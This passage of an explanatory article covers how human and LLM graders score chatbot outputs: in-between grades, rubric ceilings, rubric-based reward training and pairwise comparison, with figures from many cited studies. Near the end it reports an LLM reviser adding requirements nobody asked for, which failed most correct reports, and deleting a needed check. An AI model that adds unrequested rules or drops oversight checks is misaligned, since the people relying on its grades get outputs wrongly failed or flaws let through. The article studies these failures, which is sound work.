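| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. A few questions inflate their average losses, but even their median losses were 10%, 55% and 142%. Friedman and colleagues found that education, numeracy and cognitive style did little to predict who benefited from precision, and that skill, effort and training in probabilistic reasoning mattered more.

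A short calculation shows why good forecasters lose so much. If events with a forecast of p really happen with probability p, and the researcher rounds p to r, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The second term is the error added by rounding. With seven equal ranges, a forecast of 1% becomes 7.1%, and the expected score worsens by 38%, from 0.0099 to 0.0137. A forecast of 53% becomes 50%, and the score worsens by only 0.4%. Superforecasters' actual scores followed the same pattern, worsening by an average of 86% in the lowest and highest ranges but 1.8% in the middle one. Among all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, presumably because some people were overconfident.

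Few forecasters used all 101 whole percentages. About half of the forecasts were multiples of 10%, and another quarter were other multiples of 5%, so three quarters of the forecasts used only 21 values. That is still three times as many values as a scale with seven verbal categories has.

A distinction can be useful even if nobody can make it reliably in a single case. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023) argues that superforecasters can hardly tell a 42% chance from a 43% chance, yet events they put at 42% may still happen slightly less often than those they put at 43%. Rounding their forecasts would help only if such small differences were pure noise. Similarly, a single grader may often confuse a 3 with a 3+, but over hundreds of outputs the average quality of the 3+ group could still be higher.

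Unlike most graders, forecasters find out whether they were right, so they can learn how much precision their judgement supports. The study also rounded forecasts that people had already made in numbers, so it doesn't show whether people judge differently when they have to answer in words.

### Adding rankings to reviewers' scores

Reviewers can also distinguish between outputs they have given the same score by ranking them. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of reviews for the 2016 NeurIPS machine learning conference, which found that when a reviewer scored two papers, the scores were equal more than 30% of the time. Ties were even more common among papers of top and middle quality. Some conferences therefore also ask reviewers to rank the papers they review, but the people who decide which papers to accept may use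 the rankings in different ways or ignore them.

Liu and colleagues developed a method that turns each whole-number score z into a more precise score y. It chooses the values of y that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (y − m)² + λ Σ (y − z)²

Here m is the mean of the new scores for the same paper. The first part pulls reviewers' scores for a paper toward each other, and the second keeps each new score near the original. A larger λ gives more weight to the original scores. No score may move by more than half a point. Each reviewer's new scores must follow that reviewer's ranking, with a gap of 0.05 between ranked papers.

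Suppose a reviewer gives papers P and Q a 6 each and ranks P higher. Two other reviewers give P a 7 and Q a 5. With λ = 1, the reviewer's new scores are 6.33 for P and 5.67 for Q, because the other reviewers also scored P higher. If the reviewer had ranked Q higher, the new scores would be 5.975 for P and 6.025 for Q. The order would still follow the reviewer's ranking, but the other reviewers' scores would keep the gap as small as the method allows.

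The researchers tested the method on 426 papers from another machine learning conference, ICLR 2017, with three reviews each. They reduced the original scores from ten levels to five, then checked how well the method recovered their original order. It made about 30% fewer ranking errors than the better of two simpler methods. It also reduced the share of tied pairs from about 32% on the five-level scale to less than 3.4%.

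Real rankings may contain less information than the ones used here. The conference had not collected rankings, so the researchers derived them from the ten-level scores they were trying to recover. Reviewers were also anonymous, so the researchers assigned the reviews to imaginary reviewers at random. Real reviewers may rank tied papers carelessly. They may also be unable to compare a paper with an incomplete experiment to one with a narrow topic, which is why the method accepts partial rankings.

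A developer could apply the same method to chatbot answers, but should use the original grades to measure how much graders agree. The method moves graders' scores toward each other, so the new scores would make the graders seem more consistent than they were.

### When two categories are both defensible

Suppose another answer about medicines gives the right dose and mentions all three interactions between the patient's medicines, but doesn't warn against alcohol. The rubric requires "every dangerous interaction" and doesn't specify whether alcohol counts. The answer earns a 3 if alcohol counts and a 4 if it doesn't. A grader who can't decide between these readings might well give it a 3.5, though neither reading supports that grade. The answer would then have the same grade as the earlier one that mentioned two of the three interactions, even though only the earlier answer falls between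 the two levels.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study outputs that have several correct grades because the rubric can validly be interpreted in more than one way. They call this rating indeterminacy. When a grader has to pick one category, the grade looks definite even if the grader was in doubt.

The single choices of a whole group don't reveal the doubt either. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 graders, 70 give an answer a 3 and 30 give it a 4:

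| | Accept only 3 | Accept 3 or 4 | Accept only 4 | Total who accept 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Second group | 30 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

In the second group, the 40 graders who would accept either grade all chose the lower one out of caution. Most graders in the group think a 4 is acceptable, but the group's recorded grades are identical to the first group's. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proved that a grader's single choice reveals which grades they would accept only if there is an option for each combination of grades they might accept. A yes-or-no question, for example, needs a "maybe" for graders who find both answers reasonable.

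On a scale from 1 to 5, developers could let graders mark either one category or two neighbouring ones. This allows nine responses, as half points do, but "3 or 4" means the grader is unsure which category fits, while 3.5 places the output between them. Converting every "3 or 4" to 3.5 before averaging removes this distinction. Reporting the share of graders who accept each category is better. A medical team could then show an answer to patients only if, say, 90% of graders accept a 4.

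Forced choices can also lead developers to select the wrong LLM grader. Suppose people and an LLM accept the same grades for every output, but when in doubt people choose the lower grade and the LLM chooses the higher one. They will seem to disagree, and a worse LLM that also chooses the lower grade may seem to agree with people more. In tests with 11 grading tasks and nine LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that LLM graders selected the usual way, by comparing their grades with people's forced choices, performed up to 31% worse than those selected using all acceptable grades.

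A case study of toxic comments in the earlier version shows how much the missing information can matter. The dataset contained only single choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If this never happened, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five LLMs and agreed with people on 61% of comments. If it happened 40% of the time, Sonnet's agreement fell to 42%, while Mistral Small's rose from 6% to 100%. Mistral Small probably treated nearly every comment as toxic, and the second assumption made nearly every comment count as toxic for people too. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because the original graders could not record their doubts.

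Collecting this information may also save effort. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one grade per output from a complete set of options was as useful for selecting an LLM grader as three grades per output from an incomplete set.

Graders who are allowed to mark two categories can use that option to avoid hard decisions. Some doubts also have nothing to do with the rubric. A grader who doesn't know whether two medicines interact should look it up instead of marking both categories. Li and colleagues, who allowed fractional grades on all three of their scales, describe in-between values as a common way for experts to show different levels of certainty. A 3.5 could then mean either a mediocre answer or an unsure expert, so the instructions should specify which.

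### Checking whether in-between grades carry information

In-between grades are more likely to reflect quality if graders give the same grades when they re-grade the outputs without seeing their earlier grades. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a grader who always adds a plus to long answers will also be consistent. Agreement with other graders rules out purely personal habits, but several graders may share a preference for long answers. The most convincing evidence is that the grades predict something measured separately, such as whether users solved their problem or how many errors an expert found.

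A developer can test this by having graders choose a whole number and then add a plus or minus if the output deserves one. Some weeks later, the graders repeat the task with the outputs in a new order. Suppose 90 outputs get a 3 both times, and graders use 3−, 3 and 3+ equally often. If the signs were random, about 30 outputs would get the same grade twice, and chance would usually produce between 21 and 39 matches. Fifty matches would show that graders can repeat the distinction. The developer can compare two graders in the same way.

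For the outside test, the developer compares outputs with the same whole-number grade. Suppose users solved their problem with 62 of 100 answers graded 3+ and with 45 of 100 graded 3−. The difference is 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 31, so the signs probably add information to the whole number. If there were no difference in a large sample, the developer could drop the signs.

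LLM graders need the repetition test too. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that LLMs' grades for the same text varied almost arbitrarily between runs in the worst cases. If an LLM grades one output 3.4 and another 3.6 in a single run, that difference may therefore disappear in the next.

The forum post *precision of sets of forecasts* uses a hypothetical forecaster who puts the chance of a missile test at 24.566% to raise the question of when extra digits become noise. Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts step by step, and a developer can do the same with decimal grades, rounding them to tenths, then to half points, then to whole numbers, and measuring after each step how well they predict the outside result. If half points predict it as well as tenths but better than whole numbers, graders need half points and nothing finer.

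Even if the test succeeds, some 3.5s may not mark outputs of intermediate quality. If half of the outputs graded 3.5 would deserve a 3 under a clearer rubric and the other half a 4, their average result would still fall between those of the 3s and the 4s. Graders can distinguish intermediate quality from an unclear rubric by adding a short reason to each in-between grade. For example, "mentions two of the three interactions" describes an answer between the levels, while "not clear whether alcohol counts" identifies a gap in the rubric.

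## When outputs outgrow the written standard

In-between grades can't separate outputs that already meet the description of the top level. Suppose a rubric for answers about medicines gives its highest grade, a 5, to answers that state the right dose, list every dangerous interaction and are clearly worded. Two chatbots' answers meet all three requirements, but one also explains what to do about a missed dose and which symptoms need a doctor at once. Both get a 5. As chatbots improve, more of their answers get a 5, and the grades stop showing which are better.

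### How a ceiling hides progress

In the threshold model, suppose the highest threshold is at 4.5 and graders' noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If two answers have qualities of 4.3 and 4.7, about 35 graders per answer are enough to detect the difference. If both answers improve by one point, to 5.3 and 5.7, the gap between them is the same, but they get a 5 in 95% and 99% of gradings, so detecting the difference takes about 215 graders per answer. A sixth category, with its threshold at 5.5, would bring the number back to about 35.

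By 2024, human grades of chatbot answers were crowded near the top of the scale. The mean coherence grade in *HelpSteer2* was 3.64 out of 4. If the grades were whole numbers, at least 64% of them were 4s, because a smaller share would give a lower mean even if all the others were 3s.

A grading procedure can produce a large share of top grades even when outputs haven't outgrown the rubric. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a chat-based exam in which an LLM grader gave the top grade to 20 of 40 students' attempts. When a different LLM graded the complete transcripts under the same rubric, it gave the top grade to only 2. The researchers then repeated the regrading with the original LLM and found that the difference came from the procedure, not the choice of LLM. During the exam, the LLM had updated its assessment after every turn. It apparently gave students too much credit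 for points they made only after detailed follow-up questions, an error that a new top level would not have corrected.

Graders also differ in how readily they give the top grade. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had three LLMs grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems, using a general scale from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as a pass, the strictest LLM passed 12.5% of the correct reports and the most lenient passed 79.2%. Before changing a rubric, a developer could ask two experts, working separately, to compare pairs of outputs that both got a 5. If the experts usually prefer the same output in a pair, the rubric is giving the top grade to outputs that they can tell apart.

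A checklist can't distinguish between outputs when they all meet every criterion. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a yes-or-no criterion separates outputs, using the standard deviation of its verdicts, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of outputs that meet it. This is 0.5 when half of the outputs meet the criterion, 0.22 when 95% do and 0 when all or none do. The researchers used this measure as part of a reward for an LLM that writes rubrics. However, the measure can't show whether a criterion matters. For example, verdicts on whether an answer uses headings may vary a lot without reflecting quality.

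### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Ceilings are especially costly in training. Developers usually train a chatbot to produce highly graded answers while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the known solution to this problem, in which the trained model produces an answer with a probability proportional to

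(original probability) × e^(r/β)

Here r is the answer's grade, from 0 to 1, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. When β is 0.05, training raises the probability of an answer graded 1.0 by a factor of 7.4 relative to one graded 0.9, and by a factor of about 22,000 relative to one graded 0.5. The trained chatbot therefore almost always produces answers graded near the top, and its quality depends on whether those grades are right.

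Zhang and colleagues derive the average quality of the trained chatbot's answers:

∫ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer graded u. An answer's quality is the share of the original model's answers that it beats. The values in the table come from the formula with β = 0.05.

| Errors in the grades | Share of the original model's answers that the average new answer beats |
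|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Worst fifth of answers in reverse order | 95% |
| Best fifth in random order | 90% |
| Best fifth in reverse order | 84% |

A ceiling most resembles the third row, because the grades do not rank the best answers. Reversing the order of the worst fifth of answers makes no visible difference, since the trained chatbot hardly ever produces them. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that grades which correctly order only the best 10% of answers can bring training close to the best possible result. These calculations assume that training reaches the exact solution, which real training only approximates.

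### Sharper criteria from two strong answers

To find criteria that distinguish between strong answers, Zhang and colleagues give an LLM two answers to the same prompt and the current rubric. The LLM looks for differences between the answers and writes new criteria or sharpens old ones. In the repeated version, a second LLM scores a pool of answers with the revised rubric, and the two highest-scoring answers become the next pair. Two strong answers to a prompt about a patient with serious symptoms were tied until the first LLM added a criterion that only one of them met, which was to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

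The researchers trained a small chatbot with rubrics they had refined in different ways. The LLM GPT-4.1 then judged its answers against those of a fixed comparison model. The last two columns of the table show how often the rubric scores ranked two answers in the same order as GPT-4.1 did.

| Rubric | Wins, health | Wins, finance | Same order, strong answers | Same order, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
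| First draft | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The figures for strong answers are below 50% partly because the researchers counted ties as errors. Comparing one good pair with one great pair is cleanest, since both rubrics had the same number of refinements. The great pair helped more with strong answers and slightly less with weak ones. Good pairs more often led the LLM to correct mistakes in the rubric, while great pairs more often led it to split a complex criterion into parts. Using four pairs helped even more, but some of that gain may come from having more criteria.

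GPT-4.1 also wrote the criteria, so the trained chatbot may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4.1 in particular rates highly. The researchers chose this arrangement to rule out a mismatch between the training and testing standards. The chatbot's score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, also rose from 0.300 with the first-draft rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. In longer training runs, chatbots trained with first-draft rubrics soon peaked and then got worse, while the most refined rubrics delayed this decline.

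### Adding criteria during training

A chatbot's answers can outgrow a rubric during a single training run. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, so an answer that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets the same full marks as one that adds an unnecessary fact about calcium carbonate.

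In one method, before each training update, the current chatbot and an earlier version answer the same prompt. An LLM compares eight pairs of answers and turns the differences into about eight new criteria, which are added to the human-written ones. On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, a chatbot trained this way had a win rate of 55.0%, compared with 46.4% for one trained with the human-written criteria alone. When the LLM drew criteria from single answers instead of pairs, the win rate was 48.1%.

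Much of this gain may come from longer answers, which tend to win on AlpacaEval. After a correction for length, the new method scored 30.4%, compared with 28.0% for the fixed human-written criteria. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with definite answers, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four more questions answered correctly.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the possible error in the direction of each training step shrinks as the total weight of the missing criteria falls. This proof supports adding criteria only if they belong to the true standard. In the limewater example, a criterion that rewarded calling the reaction specific to carbon dioxide would reward a mistake, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Rewards from different stages of training are hard to compare because the rubric changes from one update to the next. The researchers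 therefore tracked progress on a separate set of prompts with only the original human-written criteria.

### Can any fixed rubric miss quality entirely?

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes the loss of detail among the best answers as a basic limit of rubrics. Checking an answer against each criterion separates poor answers from acceptable ones, but often does not separate good answers from excellent ones. The survey cites a training study in which rubric scores bunched together among the best candidates and quickly levelled off.

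*CARMO* (2024) uses a proof to argue that as tasks become more varied, the probability that a fixed rubric still tracks true quality approaches zero, however carefully people design it.

The proof treats each criterion as a list of values, one for every possible output. All weighted sums of n criteria lie in a space of at most n dimensions. If the space of all possible lists has more dimensions than that, some list varies between outputs but is uncorrelated with every weighted sum. If the true quality scores form such a list, the rubric predicts quality no better than a constant guess.

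For example, suppose a rubric checks whether an answer is accurate and whether it is well written, and all four combinations are equally common. Suppose also that true quality is 1 for answers with exactly one of these merits and 0 for the rest. Then neither criterion, nor any weighted sum of the two, correlates with true quality. The proof is valid, but hardly anyone prefers answers with only one of these merits to answers with both. The proof shows that such a standard exists, but not how likely we are to encounter one, so it can't support the survey's claim about a probability approaching zero.

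People pick criteria they believe matter, so real criteria are not a random choice from all possible lists. Asgari and colleagues applied the same three general checks to summaries of 38 conversations. The checks passed 86% of the summaries that people had labelled consistent with the conversation and failed 77% of the inconsistent ones. This was a single kind of task, but the correlation between the checks and the human labels was far from zero.

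The proof also covers only weighted sums. In the example, the rule "exactly one of the two" would predict quality perfectly from the same two criteria.

*CARMO* uses the proof to argue for writing new criteria for each prompt, but the proof applies equally to that method. Any method of choosing criteria still gives each output one score, and if we treat that score as a single criterion, we can construct a true quality that it misses entirely. A method can avoid this only by learning something about the true standard, for instance from people's judgements, which developers can also use to improve a fixed rubric.

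### Why graders depart from preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, defended teachers' overall judgement of essays, designs and other open-ended university work. Experienced teachers sometimes find a work brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, so its scores can't add up to the top grade. Other works do well on every criterion but seem mediocre as a whole. Sometimes the teacher can name a decisive quality that is missing from the criteria. Some teachers then adjust the scores until the total matches their overall judgement, which hides the real reason from the student.

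Sadler explains these cases as a sampling problem. Published lists commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 for written work, so any usable rubric leaves out most of them. Under his strict test, a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that doesn't excel on all the criteria, or a work that is strong on all of them but not of high quality.

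His evidence comes from conversations with academics, and he doesn't estimate how often these conflicts occur. A developer could check a particular rubric by asking experts to pick the best 20 answers from a large set without seeing the rubric, then counting how many had missed the top grade. The experts would then read 20 answers with top grades and mark any they considered ordinary.

Graders of AI outputs also discover criteria as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine experienced developers who graded LLM outputs as good or bad. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first required every name the LLM extracted from a text to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this only of most names. Another was unsure how to treat hashtags and said, "I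 think it's hard to know until you see it." The paper suggests that criteria may never settle, because new outputs keep changing what people look for, though the sessions were too short to test this.

The developers may have changed "every" to "most" because they realised that their first rule was needlessly strict, or because they had become used to mediocre outputs, much as a batch can shift a grader's thresholds. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about criteria written while reading outputs. Some themes became less common when experts and lay users worked this way, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. New criteria are more convincing if they still seem right to people who haven't seen the outputs.

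### Why keep the criteria fixed

One of the nine developers twice gave an output a bad grade they no longer agreed with, only to be consistent with earlier grades. This kept the outputs comparable. If a team instead requires every name to be a proper noun in January and only most of them in June, the share of outputs that pass can rise even if the LLM hasn't improved.

Fixed criteria are also fairer. Sadler acknowledges that publishing a list of criteria creates an implicit contract with students, who expect grades to depend only on what is in it. Adding criteria during grading can also make developers' comparisons of chatbots unfair. Suppose a grader admires one chatbot's advice about missed doses and adds a criterion for it. Another chatbot's equally useful advice about storing the medicine gets no credit, because nobody added a criterion for that.

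In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an LLM write the criteria from the prompt alone, before any answers exist, so that every answer to that prompt has to meet the same requirements. They add a separate overall score from 0 to 10, because judging criteria one at a time can miss how the merits of a strong answer work together. This score may reflect qualities the criteria leave out, but it can't change the criteria.

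A third reason is that revisions can bring in the reviser's private standards. Asgari and colleagues asked LLMs to review rubrics for gaps and ambiguity over four rounds. One rubric passed 97% of correct reports before the review but, in one run, only 6% afterward. The LLM had added requirements that were not part of the task, such as giving advice on how to fix each weakness. Even small error rates add up when an output has to pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, independently of one another, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct outputs pass all ten.

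The same LLM also made another rubric too lenient. It deleted a check for any other real weakness that a report had missed, calling the check vague. The rubric had caught every report with an unexpected omission, but after the review it caught 25% of them in one run and 8% in another. People who can add or drop criteria while grading could cause similar shifts, and those shifts would be harder to notice if nobody recorded the changes.

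### Four ways to make room at the top

The first remedy is a scale with no upper limit. On the psychologist Gunnar Borg's CR10 scale for sensations such as exertion and pain, 10 stands for an extremely strong sensation, but people can give a higher number if they feel something stronger. A developer could let graders go above 5 for exceptional outputs. The existing levels would keep their descriptions, so old grades would remain usable. However, grades such as 6 or 8 would have no descriptions, and one enthusiastic grader could distort the mean. If nine graders give an answer a 5 and the tenth gives it a 15, the mean is 6, although nine saw nothing exceptional. The median or the share of grades above 5 would be a better summary.

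A developer can also add a new top level with its own description. Adding a 6 above the old 5 is safer than rewriting the 5, because the developer can then merge the 5s and 6s to compare new grades with old ones. The comparison is still imperfect, since a new label can change how graders use the others. If outputs keep improving, graders will eventually give most of them a 6 as well.

Alternatively, graders can leave the grade unchanged and describe any merit outside the rubric in a separate note. This keeps grades comparable and makes personal preferences visible. If several graders independently note the same merit, such as "explains what to do about a missed dose", it can later become a criterion. Until then, the grades don't distinguish outputs that have this merit from those that don't.

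The most thorough remedy is to revise the rubric between rounds and regrade a shared set of outputs. Suppose an old chatbot averaged 4.6 under the old rubric and a new chatbot averages 3.9 under a stricter one. If the same graders apply the new rubric to the old chatbot's answers and the average falls to 3.4, the new chatbot is ahead by 0.5. No formula could calculate that 3.4 from the old grades alone, because an answer that got a 5 under the old rubric might get a 4, a 5 or a 6 under the new one. Developers therefore need to keep the outputs as well as the grades.

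### Rules for revising a rubric

Revising a rubric requires evidence from outside it. Asgari and colleagues had an LLM write test reports and revise a rubric whenever a report's grade differed from the one the LLM had intended. The grades matched on at least 71 of 72 tests, yet the rubric failed 94% of correct reports because the LLM had written the tests to its own mistaken standard. When the LLM was given 36 reports with reliable pass or fail labels, a single revision raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to more than 80%.

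A developer can also use the labels to judge individual checks. If several checks fail the same output, they share the credit equally when the output is flawed, or the blame when it is correct. If only one check fails a flawed output, deleting that check would let the output pass, so Asgari and colleagues block the deletion. They also block any new check that fails a correct output. They protect checks that came from people or from labelled examples, because a small labelled set may not contain the rare flaw that a check is meant to catch.

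With both protections, nine of ten series of revisions stayed within five percentage points of their starting quality. Neither protection was enough alone. All the LLMs were Claude models, and the reports were synthetic. On two sets of texts with human labels, using both protections prevented the decline in one set and only part of it in the other.

Developers should also grade the same outputs under the old and new versions before adopting a change. In *RubricArmor* (2026), an LLM reviewer compares the two sets of verdicts. The reviewer may approve a revision only if the new criteria catch a confirmed fault for a justified reason and don't exclude valid answers.

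This comparison may also show that new wording has little effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for grading medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. The LLM graders often failed to change their verdicts as they should have. Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA in 32.2%. Another LLM wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers also checked them by hand. An LLM grader that doesn't respond to a reversal may well not respond to a subtler revision.

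### Research, product testing and safety thresholds

In research, it is usually best to fix the rubric before anyone sees the outputs and to report notes or an overall score separately. If the grades then cluster at the top, the researchers can add a level and regrade every system's outputs. Changing the criteria halfway through would favour whichever system's outputs prompted the change. Open-ended grades are useful in a pilot study, where the aim is to find out how far outputs exceed the current top level.

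Product teams need to find the next improvement, so they benefit more from regular revisions with a shared set of outputs. They can also test whether an edit makes their graders too strict or too lenient. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how the team behind an educational product tested its LLM graders before and after rubric edits, using one set of benchmark responses that the graders should rarely flag and one set of egregious failures that they should catch. An edit that reduces false alarms is not an improvement if the graders then miss serious failures.

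A ceiling is not in itself a problem for a pass/fail safety threshold. If every answer gives a safe dose, every answer should pass, and exceptional merit elsewhere should never make up for a dangerous dose. The threshold needs specific conditions, because a high pass mark on a general scale is a poor substitute. With one of the LLMs that Asgari and colleagues tested, a pass mark of 4 passed 58% of the reports that had missed a weakness. A pass mark of 5 failed all of them, but also failed 44% of the correct reports. Six specific checks written by hand for each system passed 96% of the correct reports and failed every flawed one.

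A safety rubric should keep checks that every current output passes. These checks don't help graders distinguish between current outputs, but the next model may fail them. When the team discovers a new danger, it should add a check for it and regrade the outputs it has already approved.

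## Comparing outputs instead of placing them in categories

Two answers that both earn the top grade may still differ in quality, and a grader who sees them together can often tell which is better. Similarly, people can easily tell neighbouring tones apart when they hear them as a pair, but confuse them when they hear one at a time. A grader comparing two answers doesn't have to remember where a 4 ends and a 5 begins, or decide what "excellent" means.

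### Pairs, rankings and best-worst choices

In a pairwise comparison, the grader compares two outputs. In a ranking, the grader puts a larger set in order, so ranking five translations gives the order of all ten pairs among them. In best-worst choice, the grader sees a few outputs, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst instead of ordering them all. If the outputs are A, B, C and D, and the grader picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. This gives the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

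*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) turns these choices into scores by subtracting the share of times graders picked an item as worst from the share of times they picked it as best. If graders see an output 80 times and pick it as best 40 times and worst 8 times, it scores 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Language researchers first used the method for single words and short phrases, and *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) extended it to whole tweets.

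### Turning choices into scores

For pairs, the usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB)))

Here qA and qB are the scores of the two outputs, or of the two chatbots that wrote them. To get from a win rate P to a difference in scores, turn the formula round:

qA − qB = ln(P / (1 − P))

If chatbot A beats B in 70% of comparisons, A is ahead by ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 in log-odds. If B beats C in 60%, B is ahead by 0.41. A should then lead C by 1.25 and beat it in about 78% of comparisons, even if nobody has compared the two yet.

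The size of these differences depends on the graders' noise as well as on quality. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes a version of the model that divides qA − qB by a noise level for each prompt. The win rate depends only on the result of that division, so a 70% win rate could come from a lead of 0.85 with a noise level of 1, or from a lead of 1.69 with a noise level of 2. A chatbot that wins 70% of comparisons on medical questions and 60% on poems may therefore be equally far ahead on both, if graders' judgements of poems are noisier.

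### When comparing takes fewer judgements

Suppose graders sense the quality of each of the earlier outputs, 3.6 and 3.8, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.7. The difference between the two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √2 ≈ 0.99, so the better output wins only 58% of comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons are needed at different noise levels to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, as before.

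| Noise in each reading | Better output wins | Comparisons needed | Outputs read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58% | about 300 | about 600 |
| 0.5 | 61% | about 155 | about 310 |
| 0.35 | 66% | about 77 | about 154 |

Whole-number ratings with noise of 0.7 needed 225 graders per output, or 450 readings for two outputs. With the same noise, comparisons need more readings than ratings because each comparison records only which output the grader preferred. Comparisons need fewer readings when the noise falls below about 0.6.

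Comparisons are probably less noisy than category ratings. In the earlier example, the noise of 0.7 combined 0.5 from reading the outputs and 0.5 from wavering thresholds. Choosing between two outputs requires no thresholds between grades, so only the 0.5 from reading would remain. A grader's strictness also cancels out because it applies to both outputs. Seeing the outputs together may make the reading more accurate, for example if one answer contains a warning that the other lacks. But none of this is certain, and two long answers may be harder to keep in mind than one.

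### Ratings and comparisons of the same outputs

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared two ways of having crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. In one, twenty workers rated each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. In the other, called best-worst choice, workers picked the most positive and the most negative of four terms. Both methods used the same total number of responses. Kiritchenko and Mohammad then split each method's responses in half at random and correlated the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choice and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choice and 0.17 for ratings. When workers rated the same term twice, they gave a different rating 37% of the time.

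Best-worst choice reached 0.95 with 30% as many responses as the ratings needed. However, Kiritchenko and Mohammad count one choice among four terms as one response. The ratings took ten readings per term, while best-worst choice took three responses per term with four terms to read in each, or twelve readings. The method saves effort with single words, which are quick to read, but might save none with page-long answers.

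In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), Wolfert and Kucherenko had each of 100 people compare pairs of videos and also rate the same videos from 1 to 5. The videos showed a talking avatar whose gestures came from three computer models. The reliability of the mean of 12 people's judgements was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. Comparing two videos took 25 seconds and rating both took 31, although people could play the videos simultaneously only when comparing them. Both methods led to the same conclusions about the models, and people didn't clearly prefer either method. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), only eight people judged image captions, and comparisons were again faster and more consistent than ratings.

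*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested professional translators on news articles. The same three translators judged each translation in three ways, and the researchers then compared ten pairs of translation systems of similar quality. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha.

| Method | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German | Significant differences between systems |
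|---|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 | 6 of 10 |
| Mark errors, two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 | 6 of 10 |
| Choose the better of two, without marking errors | 0.238 | 0.240 | 8 of 10 |

Choosing the better of two translations cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, and the two methods ranked nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order. But choosing the better translation improved agreement only slightly, and it was compared with marking errors rather than with choosing a category.

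The experiment also shows one way that comparison can reduce noise. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators who saw them separately marked the same words in both 27% of the time. A year later, the same translators judged translations in pairs, and the figure rose to 68% for translations shown together. It also rose to 47% for translations that were not shown together, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

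Other results favour ratings or show no difference. In the chatbot experiment by Santhanam and Shaikh, ranking three replies was no more reliable than rating them in six categories once differences in how harshly graders scored were excluded. Ranking removes those differences automatically because every grader assigns the same set of ranks. The whole task took an average of 32.5 minutes with ranking and 33 minutes with ratings.

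*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on ratings and on preferences collected for the same answers. On RewardBench, where a model has to score the better of two answers higher, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 out of 100, and one trained only on which answer people preferred scored 91.5.

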